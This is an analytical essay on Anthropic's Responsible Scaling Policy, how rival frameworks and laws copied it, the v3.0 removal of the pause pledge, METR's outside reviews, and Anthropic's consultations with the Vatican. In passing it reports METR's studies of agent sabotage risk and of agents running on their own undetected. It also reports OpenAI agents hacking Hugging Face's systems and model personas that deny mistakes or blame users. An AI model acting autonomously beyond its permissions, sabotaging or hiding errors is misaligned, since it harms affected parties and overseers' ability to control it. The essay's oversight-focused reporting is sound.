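Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that any model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Because the developer itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, a less careful company could have used the same results to justify continuing without the safeguards.

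Karnofsky credits the policy with getting the classifiers into use. The classifiers created work for many departments and sometimes blocked legitimate customers, so he thinks Anthropic would not have made them as strong without a written, company-wide goal. He is not a neutral source, but other developers have since added similar classifiers, which suggests that the practice was feasible.

Keeping the safeguards working has been harder. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In hindsight it rated the risk worse, though still no higher than "low". Anthropic (2026) also admits, in its public record of the policy's versions, that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other tests. Outsiders know about these lapses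 because Anthropic reported them, which is to its credit, but what an independent inspector would have found is not known.

### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic writes that both companies followed "within a few months", although DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's own policy. Days after DeepMind's announcement, 16 companies at an AI summit in Seoul promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined them later.

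METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed that December. The nine that followed the first three came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. At least eight of the 20 companies that had made the Seoul promise were therefore still not on METR's list.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
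| Safeguards on the use of dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The policies also cover many of the same dangers. Eleven of the twelve address chemical or biological weapons, eleven address cyberattacks, and six address AI that could automate AI research. Their wording is similar too. Anthropic wrote of people with undergraduate science degrees, Microsoft of a medium-skilled person with a science education, OpenAI of "novices" with a basic technical background, and the Emirati company G42 of someone with only introductory biology experience. Some of this similarity may come from shared advisers or METR's drafts rather than from copying Anthropic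 directly.

The policies differ in purpose. Cohere's covers malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are real problems but far less severe than the catastrophes METR and Anthropic had in mind. Cohere could join the list of companies with a frontier safety policy without adopting the central idea. Other developers went further than Anthropic in some areas. Google DeepMind, for example, added thresholds for harmful manipulation and for models that act against their developers' intentions.

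### What rivals did not adopt

The halting conditions are weaker in practice than they look in a table. Eight developers wrote that they would stop developing a model under certain conditions, but each developer judges whether those conditions have arisen and can rewrite its policy. The accountability sections are weaker still, because METR counts statements of intent to use internal or external oversight, which may mean only reports to the company's own board.

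No frontier safety policy gives an outsider the kind of power over a model's release that the MSC's auditors have over a fishery's certificate. Anthropic had not accepted such outside control, so its rivals could not have copied it from Anthropic. The first company to adopt a practice can also limit what its competitors think they have to do.

### Did governments cause the spread?

The companies signed in Seoul at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, so an official request is the main rival explanation for the policies that followed. The timing supports this explanation. METR had three policies to compare in August 2024. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish theirs by the Paris summit, and on 8 February 2025, two days before it began, METR published a list that named eight companies. Companies that were only following Anthropic's example would have had no reason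 to finish their policies just before that deadline.

Government pressure may have influenced the earliest followers too. Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. OpenAI published its framework after both that request and Anthropic's announcement.

METR and Anthropic had published the structure of the Seoul commitments eight months before governments asked companies to sign them. The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks, explain how they would stay below them, and hold back a model if they could not. Most plausibly, METR and Anthropic supplied the design and a working example, while governments persuaded most of the later companies to adopt it. Large buyers such as Walmart played the same part as governments did here when the fish label spread. It is much harder to say whether governments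 would have asked for something similar without Anthropic. They were already worried about the same risks in 2023, but they might have settled for general principles if no company had shown that it could operate under a more specific policy.

### What the laws took over

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to have safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to define risk levels by what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. It also asks them to continue only if they find the risks acceptable.

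These rules apply to companies that would not have adopted a safety policy voluntarily, and they make it harder for a developer to abandon its policy altogether. They copy the format of the voluntary policies more than the substance. California requires a company to follow its own framework but does not set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. The European code comes closer to a pause commitment, although developers are the first to judge which risks are acceptable.

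Anthropic supported the Californian bill, and doing so added little burden because the company already had a policy. It now publishes a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. The law requires Anthropic to follow that framework, but not to keep the promises in its RSP, which remains voluntary.

Karnofsky concluded from this experience that officials cared a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, and that they were much more willing to require what developers already did. If he is right, a company that adopts a practice first can make a rule possible, but the rule will probably require little more than the company already does.

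### Version 3.0 drops the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped the earlier description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and more careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

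The new policy has two lists of safeguards. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, including maintaining its ASL-3 protections. The second covers more ambitious measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but no longer promises to take alone, such as security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers from stealing a model.

Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a very powerful model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is under control. If all the rivals with such models can make that argument, it will match them, delaying if necessary. If a single rival introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. The first two promises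 would be valuable in a careful industry, but neither applies in a close race with at least one careless developer.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with more disclosure. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fourth update since February. In the first of those updates, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which any company can do with or without a policy.

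### Anthropic's own verdict on its race to the top

When it released version 3.0, Anthropic also credited the old policy with three successes: the policy had pushed the company's staff to build stronger safeguards, ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and other developers and several governments had adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic was less satisfied with the rest. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear public warning, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous for that. The American federal government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the safeguards for more powerful models seemed impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND had concluded that the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state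 hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

This assessment is unusually frank for a company writing about its own flagship policy. It still gives the RSP more credit for other companies' policies than the evidence allows, because it does not separate Anthropic's influence from that of the governments that asked for those policies. The race to the top worked where companies could adopt a new practice without losing ground to competitors, but it had not yet produced anything that would require several companies to give up an advantage at the same time.

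Karnofsky once expected companies in such a race to compete over the text of their policies. He now thinks that policies matter mostly because they give more influence to employees who already care about safety, and that rivals then feel pressure to match the visible results. If so, METR's count of policies measures only the first step in that process.

### Was it a broken promise?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they argue that it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to make a commitment it would not keep. Under the old policy, Anthropic also had a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could have forced it to stop. Williams and Freund welcomed the Risk Reports and pointed out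 that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use.

They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas a long report conceding high risk would probably attract much less attention. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. They argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

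Other critics saw a betrayal. Some recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and said that people had made career decisions based on that. They argued that a promise a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers on safety, has also criticised weakened pledges.

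In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky answered that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always allowed for the possibility that other developers would not follow similar rules. He conceded that it had been easy to think the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He added that he had wanted the policies to speed up work on safeguards and give regulators something to build on, and that a voluntary pause across the industry had never been one of his main goals.

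The details of the exception support the critics. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer racing towards imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A reader of the first version had good reason to think the promise was close to unconditional. In 2026 Anthropic did not use the exception but removed the promise itself, before the situation that was supposed to justify an exception had occurred.

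That does not settle whether the new policy is worse. If Anthropic was never going to pause, the old text protected its reputation with the promise of a sacrifice it would not make. Removing the text ended that protection, at least among people who noticed. But a promise can also change what a company is willing to do, because breaking it is embarrassing. Karnofsky relies on this effect when he argues that the new Roadmap will motivate Anthropic's staff.

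### Can the leader also weaken the norm?

Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Many had modelled those policies on Anthropic's, and if the company best known for safety called its own commitments unrealistic, it would be hard to blame a rival for agreeing. Anthropic cannot easily take credit for the spread of these policies without accepting some responsibility if they weaken.

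The weakening began before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and others contributed to it. In their 2023 proposal, METR's staff had recommended an exception for companies whose rivals were rushing ahead. Anthropic widened its own exception in October 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, added a clause that allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also dropped its separate threshold for persuasion in that revision, though Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation that September.

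This makes the influence of version 3.0 hard to isolate. If a competitor drops a halting condition in 2027, it may be following Anthropic, or both companies may be responding to the same competition. A statement from the competitor about its reasons would help, as would a comparison between companies that modelled their policies on the RSP and companies that did not.

The refrigerator case suggests why a written policy is easier to reverse than a product. Once Bosch and Liebherr had converted their factories, Foron's bankruptcy gave them no reason to convert them back, but a developer can delete a paragraph of its safety policy with almost no effort. Laws make the norm less dependent on its first adopter, since California will still require frameworks whatever Anthropic does, but they do more to ensure that a policy exists than that it is strict.

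There has been some movement in the other direction since February 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in how the company monitors its own AI agents, and METR published the results in March. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Within seven months, a second developer had accepted an unusually intrusive kind of outside scrutiny that no policy or law required.

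### METR reviews Anthropic's reports

Until 2026, METR's outside reviews of company risk reports mostly concerned Anthropic. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with access to the redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, 2025). In March 2026 it reviewed a second report on sabotage risk, again with access to the unredacted text (METR, 2026).

That May, METR (2026) published a sharper review of part of Anthropic's first full Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR found the evidence for this inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR expected Anthropic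 to correct the public version.

METR would probably not have published this if it had lost its independence. Anthropic kept working with METR, which reviewed two sections of the next Risk Report that autumn. Still, criticizing a company's reasoning is easier than disputing its conclusion, and METR has not yet had to tell the public that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to use.

Anthropic's own rules require little of this scrutiny. Under version 3.0, it must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams and the published text omits important information. In April 2026 the company gave the trust that elects some of its directors the power to request a review. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report. The policy is stricter about who may carry out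 a required review. A reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. Open Philanthropy's 2017 arrangement with OpenAI would not have met a similar standard.

### The four-company assessment

In February and March 2026 METR tried a different approach and assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have kept going if the company had seriously tried to shut them down. METR expected this conclusion to become less reassuring within months.

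Earlier assessments had mostly examined one model around the time of its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that examining a whole company at regular intervals is more promising, because a developer may use a powerful model internally long before selling it, or without ever selling it. Including four companies also reduced the problem of selective engagement, since none of them could present the assessment as a special mark of trust. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between them.

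METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms of its work with AI companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report. Under some previous agreements, METR had needed a company's approval before publishing.

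METR is open about the concessions it made. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out before it approved the use of its information. Companies could remove or anonymise confidential details, and METR noted this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this had influenced how it designed and carried out the project.

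The most serious weakness is that companies could leave the assessment quietly. Readers of METR's report cannot tell whether xAI, Microsoft or Amazon refused to take part, received no invitation, or joined and then left. A company with something to hide could have joined, seen how the assessment was going and withdrawn without harming its reputation. But without that option, some of the four companies that took part might never have agreed to a first attempt. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

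### Money and access

METR depends on developers for access but not for income. It is funded mainly by donations, and says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading developers. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. Its supporters include Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the largest models.

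Developers give METR a large amount of free use of their models, which it would otherwise have to buy. METR discloses this, along with any conflict of interest it cannot remove. But some arrangements may stay private. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) says that the organisation's confidentiality rules can cover relationships with developers and sources of funding, as well as unreleased models.

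These rules would have prevented what happened to Epoch AI, whose benchmark belonged to the developer that paid for it, but they cannot solve the problem the academics had at Meta. Even an evaluator with $71 million sees only what a company agrees to show it, and it would lose more from a dispute than the company would.

In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the investigation and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. The office also wrote that new research suggested the operation had been broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. METR could publish its findings, but it had no power to demand data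 from the other weeks.

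## The Vatican and Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

The Catholic Church has more than a billion members and long practice in moral argument, and it can give a company a far larger public platform than any evaluator can, though it cannot test what a model is able to do, as METR can. In October 2025 Anthropic began asking Catholic scholars and priests for advice. Some of them later supported the company in its legal dispute with the Pentagon, and in May 2026 Christopher Olah, the co-founder who led the outreach, spoke beside Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican. In September 2026 The New York Times reported on what Anthropic had been doing in private.

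### Talks with Silicon Valley since 2016

The Vatican was talking to technology companies years before Anthropic existed. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* traces the contacts to about 2016, when church officials and technology leaders began meeting in Rome for what became known as the Minerva Dialogues. Participants included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had private audiences with Pope Francis. Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (2026) describes the dialogues as annual and closed-door, so outsiders have little evidence of what they achieved.

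The Vatican's first public agreement with AI companies was the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short statement of principles that its Pontifical Academy for Life published in February 2020. Microsoft and IBM were the first companies to sign. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and the network equipment maker Cisco joined in 2024. National Catholic Reporter (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed by the time of Olah's visit.

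The Rome Call was open to any company, so it favoured none of them. But it had no auditor and no procedure for expelling a signatory, much like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its first decade. It also asked little of Microsoft, which had published six principles of its own in 2018:

| Microsoft, 2018 | Rome Call, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Inclusiveness | Inclusion |
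| Accountability | Responsibility |
| Fairness | Impartiality |
| Reliability and safety | Reliability |
| Privacy and security | Security and privacy |

Protests over the police killing of George Floyd are a much better explanation than the Rome Call for three companies' decisions to restrict facial recognition in June 2020. In the same week, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Microsoft said it would not sell its system to American police until there was a national law, and Amazon suspended police use of its own system for a year. The Rome Call had named facial recognition as a technology that needed regulation, but Amazon had not signed it.

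Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit institution in Silicon Valley, had his own reasons to doubt such efforts. Around 2018, when Facebook was facing several scandals, he and his colleagues helped Google and other companies develop ethics teaching materials. He told Religion News Service that the work did not always seem to make a difference, and that he still cannot discuss some of the companies involved.

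### A search for "Catholic voices"

In October 2025 a colleague emailed Charles Camosy to introduce him to Olah, an atheist who was "looking for Catholic voices" on ethical questions about AI. Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America and a columnist for Religion News Service, contacted Green. In December Green visited Anthropic with Father Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest and former technology executive. They returned for a one-day meeting in January, and longer meetings with more religious leaders followed.

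McGuire has said that Olah contacted him about AI ethics and that Anthropic's staff "were basically asking for direct help from the Vatican", according to Omnes. They told him the industry was moving too fast. Camosy thought the company reasoned that anyone who wants ethics to have influence around the world will notice that no other institution is quite like the Catholic Church.

Anthropic found many of its advisers by referral. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* recounts that the company asked for suggested names and that Green's invitation came through a friend of a friend. This is a normal way to find experts, but people tend to recommend others who will enjoy the conversation. Green had spent years urging technology companies to improve their ethics, and McGuire had helped found an institute for that purpose with Santa Clara and the Vatican. A theologian who thought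 nobody should build such models at all would have been less likely to be recommended, even if Anthropic did not intend to exclude its harshest critics.

### Three names on Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. This long document describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. Anthropic uses it in training, partly by having Claude criticise and revise its own answers against it. Anthropic listed Green, McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe, the secretary of the Vatican's department for culture and education, among the outside commenters.

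Anthropic listed its commenters without explaining what each had proposed or what the company had changed in response, so outsiders can't confidently trace anything in the document to the three except their names. National Catholic Reporter wrote that they had contributed to the drafting, which may be accurate, but a list of commenters can't prove it.

Green describes the constitution's approach as virtue ethics, a tradition that starts from what a good person would do rather than from rules or consequences. He says Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as a good decision-maker and to make good decisions for that reason. Catholic moral theology has relied on virtue ethics since Thomas Aquinas adapted it from Aristotle in the 13th century. But many secular philosophers also work in this tradition, and Anthropic employs its own philosophers.

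The timing also suggests that Anthropic had chosen this approach before it met the priests. In late November 2025 Richard Weiss, a Claude user, published a long text that he had got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce. Amanda Askell, the Anthropic philosopher in charge of Claude's character, confirmed that the company had used such a document in training. In the text, Anthropic already asked Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules for itself. Green and McGuire did not visit until December. One of the three Catholics may have commented on an earlier draft, but nobody has published evidence of that.

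Anthropic also wrote in the constitution that Claude's moral status was deeply uncertain. The Vatican had largely closed that question a year earlier. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025 that Tighe co-wrote, treats AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. If Tighe objected to the constitution's position, he did not persuade the company. The constitution therefore shows that Anthropic consulted the clergy, but it gives no clear example of the company accepting advice it did not already agree with.

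### Support against the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, President Trump cancelled the company's $200 million Pentagon contract. His administration also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

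In March Camosy organised an amicus brief, a legal argument that outsiders submit to a court to support one side. Fourteen Catholic theologians and scholars, including Green, signed it. They argued that the Church's moral vision supported Anthropic's position and that the company "was acting as a responsible and moral corporate citizen".

In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

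Within about five months, Anthropic's religious outreach had gained it public allies. Green told The Washington Post that some Christians who attended a later meeting at the company initially wondered whether it wanted political support, a remark quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*. He decided that the staff were sincere and wanted to learn. By then he had commented on the constitution, visited the company repeatedly and signed the brief, so he was no longer a detached witness.

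The brief is still poor evidence of co-optation, because the signatories did not have to give up any Catholic principle to write it. The Vatican had been calling for limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and a theologian with no connection to Anthropic could have made the same argument. The Church's position is also stricter than the company's. Leo wrote in his encyclical that it was "not permissible" to entrust lethal, irreversible decisions to AI. Green pointed out to National Catholic Reporter that Anthropic had not ruled out autonomous weapons altogether and objected only that the technology was not yet reliable. If the weapons become reliable, the company and its Catholic supporters may disagree.

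Anthropic's refusal did not keep Claude out of war. National Catholic Reporter cites an Axios report that the Pentagon used the model in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The phrase "moral corporate citizen" is easier to defend as a description of the refusal than of the whole company.

### Theologians and programmers in San Francisco

About 15 Christian leaders met Anthropic's staff at its San Francisco headquarters in late March, though Religion News Service places the meeting in April. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who runs the University of Notre Dame's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good, attended the meeting and described it to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News ran as *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026). Anthropic first explained in plain language how its models worked. The visitors then discussed moral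 questions with the staff, from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should use a chatbot to learn to read. Sullivan found the discussion more rigorous than her discussions with other technology companies.

According to an anonymous participant's account in Business Report (2026), the visitors spent most of their time in sessions with Olah's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models. Green was struck by how much access they had to the people who build Claude. The group discussed the different "personas" that can appear in the model, including bad ones that deny a mistake or blame the user for it. Some of the religious leaders suggested giving Claude something like the Catholic sacrament of confession. Green reasoned that people on the internet rarely forgive one another, so a model trained on their writing may not learn that forgiveness is possible.

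This idea is more specific than most ethical advice to companies, and Anthropic could test it. Green understood that Anthropic was "looking for what works" and might try religious techniques to see whether they improved the model's behaviour. Researchers could train one version of a model on examples of admitting a fault and being forgiven, leave another unchanged, and compare how often each hides its mistakes. A published result would be much better evidence of influence than a list of commenters.

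Green recalled some awkward meetings and uncertainty about "what do we do with this information now that we have it". Anthropic improved the format over time and invited people from other religions. In late April it met Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Quartz describes a two-day seminar on Claude's "moral formation" that also included Muslim, Confucian, Taoist, Unitarian and African indigenous leaders. In May the company said it had consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but did not name them all.

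Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that technology companies tend to treat religion as a rule book from which they can extract moral principles. This approach suits religions built around scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, better than those in which ritual or relationships matter more. Inviting more religions does not remove the problem, because a Taoist participant, for example, may still have to translate a way of life into advice for a chatbot. Anthropic's preference for character over rules answers part of this criticism, but a developer still decides which parts of a tradition to use.

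### An atheist in the Synod Hall

Leo's encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is one of the most authoritative kinds of document a pope can issue. According to PBS, a few officials usually present an encyclical in the Vatican press room. Leo presented this one himself, the first pope to do so, in the Synod Hall on 25 May 2026. Two cardinals and two theologians also spoke, as did Olah, the only speaker from an AI company.

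Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development, first invited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei declined, and Olah went instead. "We haven't usually invited someone from the outside," a senior Vatican source told National Catholic Reporter (2026). The source said the invitation expressed the Church's desire to take part more fully in discussions about AI. The New York Times later reported that Vatican officials had chosen Anthropic because it appeared to be putting ethics first.

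Microsoft, IBM and Cisco had signed the Rome Call, the Vatican's AI principles, yet the Vatican gave its most visible place to Anthropic, which had not. The officials may have had good reasons, since signing was easy and Anthropic had lost a large contract by refusing the Pentagon. But they published no criteria, so a rival that wanted the same recognition would not have known whether to sign the Rome Call, open its laboratories to priests or refuse the Pentagon as Anthropic had. The recognition is therefore less likely to have pushed other companies to change.

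Leo did not soften his criticism for his guest. In the encyclical, he condemned the concentration of power and data in a few private hands and demanded "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight. He also warned that making AI more moral would not be enough if only a few people decided what was moral. That warning applies fairly well to a company that writes a constitution for its own model, even if the company invites bishops to comment. Unlike Leo, Pollution Probe stopped challenging business in public after it endorsed Loblaws' products.

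Olah welcomed the criticism and said that the industry's incentives affected Anthropic too. He could do this without putting Anthropic at a disadvantage, because Leo was criticising the whole industry and gave customers no reason to choose one developer over another. Olah would have found it harder to listen to the pope complain about a particular Anthropic product.

In his own speech, Leo thanked Olah and accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak". He called it a sign of hope that they could listen to each other "with our differences". He did not name the differences, and the public did not learn how serious one of them had been until four months later.

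### What The New York Times reported

On 29 September 2026 Elizabeth Dias, who covers religion for The New York Times, described private meetings and calls that Anthropic had held with religious scholars since the previous autumn. According to her report, which Hale (2026) summarised at length in *NYT*, the company wanted to raise the possibility that its models "might be conscious or have moral status". Many of the scholars had signed nondisclosure agreements.

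In April an Anthropic executive took a group of religious thinkers to dinner at an expensive tasting-menu restaurant in San Francisco. They went home with a handwritten note, a coffee mug and a copy of Claude's constitution bound in orange. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained that the company had imposed secrecy on religious leaders while "wining & dining them to the max".

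Olah read an advance copy of the encyclical a few days before the launch. In paragraph 99, Leo wrote that so-called artificial intelligences "do not undergo experiences", "do not feel joy or pain", and have no moral conscience. This alarmed Olah so much that he proposed withdrawing Anthropic from the event, according to Dias's report, as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reported that he decided to attend because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns. Two participants told The New York Times that when the delegation reached the Vatican, Olah and his team lobbied Leo's advisers to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously. Anthropic declined to discuss these conversations, according to The News International's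 *Could AI be conscious?* (2026).

Paragraph 99 did not change. Hale, a Catholic commentator, presents this as the pope holding his ground against a company that wanted to edit the Church's teaching. Catholics have reason to be pleased that the text stayed the same, but this is weak evidence of the Vatican's independence. Leo had signed the encyclical on 15 May, ten days before the launch, so any advance copy that Olah read within days of the event was probably final. Also, according to the quoted parts of the report, Olah wanted Leo's advisers to take a possibility seriously; those parts don't mention any request to rewrite a paragraph. Later Vatican documents would provide better evidence. If one of them treated machine consciousness as an open question, it would matter whether new research or social contact with Anthropic had led to the change.

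Olah also made some of his view public in his speech at the launch, which Anthropic published. He said his team had found "evidence of introspection" in its models, as well as internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this meant but thought it deserved continued discernment. Anyone who had read paragraph 99 could see that he and the pope disagreed, but the audience could not see the proposed withdrawal or the lobbying.

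Anthropic has a commercial interest in whether people think its models have feelings or moral status, though that interest could favour either answer. Customers may be more impressed by a model if respected theologians wonder whether it has feelings. But if the model did have moral status, the company might owe it something, and selling its labour would be harder to justify. Olah risked an embarrassing withdrawal over the question, which suggests he was sincere. Sincerity would not stop the company from putting pressure on its critics, and might make it more persistent.

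The accounts differ on how central machine consciousness was to the earlier meetings. Green said that participants at the March meeting discussed whether a chatbot could be called a "child of God", but that sentience was not a main subject. The anonymous participant recalled that some staff "really don't want to rule out" that they were creating something to which they owed a moral duty, while others found this framing unhelpful. Camosy remembered discussing Claude's moral status at another meeting. Dias may have found a purpose running through the whole series that people who attended one or two sessions might not have noticed.

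The nondisclosure agreements are a more serious problem than the dinner. At the launch, Olah had asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", but a critic who has signed such an agreement may be unable to report the failures he learns about. Developers have a legitimate reason to protect unreleased models, and the agreements cannot have been very strict, because Green, Sullivan, Camosy and others described their meetings to reporters in some detail. But most of them spoke well of Anthropic, and outsiders who have not seen the agreements cannot know whether a scholar with a damaging story would have been equally free to talk. DeepMind's health reviewers signed no secrecy agreement, so they were in a stronger position to report failures.

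Money seems to have played a smaller part. Sullivan directs a $50.8 million programme to develop a faith-based approach to AI ethics, but the money came from the Lilly Endowment, a charitable foundation, rather than a developer. The Vatican does not depend on Anthropic for income. Access is a likelier source of dependence. Green told Religion News Service that he now knows Olah "personally", and few ethicists at religious universities know a co-founder of a leading AI company. He would risk losing that access by attacking Anthropic.

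### A blessing or an audience?

When the Vatican announced that Olah would speak, some people feared that the pope was endorsing Anthropic. Religion News Service reported accusations of "pope washing", the use of a religious leader's reputation to distract customers from a company's other conduct. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books that it had used to train its models, and it continued to work with American defence and intelligence agencies.

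Church figures rejected this interpretation of the launch. Father Ricky Manalo, who has taken part in Vatican-linked meetings with developers, cautioned against viewing Olah's presence as a blessing on the company. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute compared it to a papal audience with a head of state. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’*, quote Boyd's view that Leo was recognising Anthropic's prominence. The comparison is imperfect because popes receive heads of state from many countries, but only one developer was on the stage, and visiting presidents do not usually help present papal teaching.

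Camosy argued instead that Olah would lend the encyclical "a kind of credibility" in Silicon Valley, where many people might otherwise ignore a papal document. This is plausible, and it explains why the Vatican would want a developer there, but it is at least as good a reason to invite several developers as to invite one.

McGuire was more concerned about missing the opportunity. He said the people building AI were worried by what they saw and had asked for partnership, so it would be "morally reprehensible" for the Church to refuse. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, praised the text itself as "a profound and prophetic document" that would define the era. Carozza chairs the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, so he too is an outside critic working with a single company. His praise does not settle whether Anthropic belonged at the launch,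 since Leo could have published the same document without Olah.

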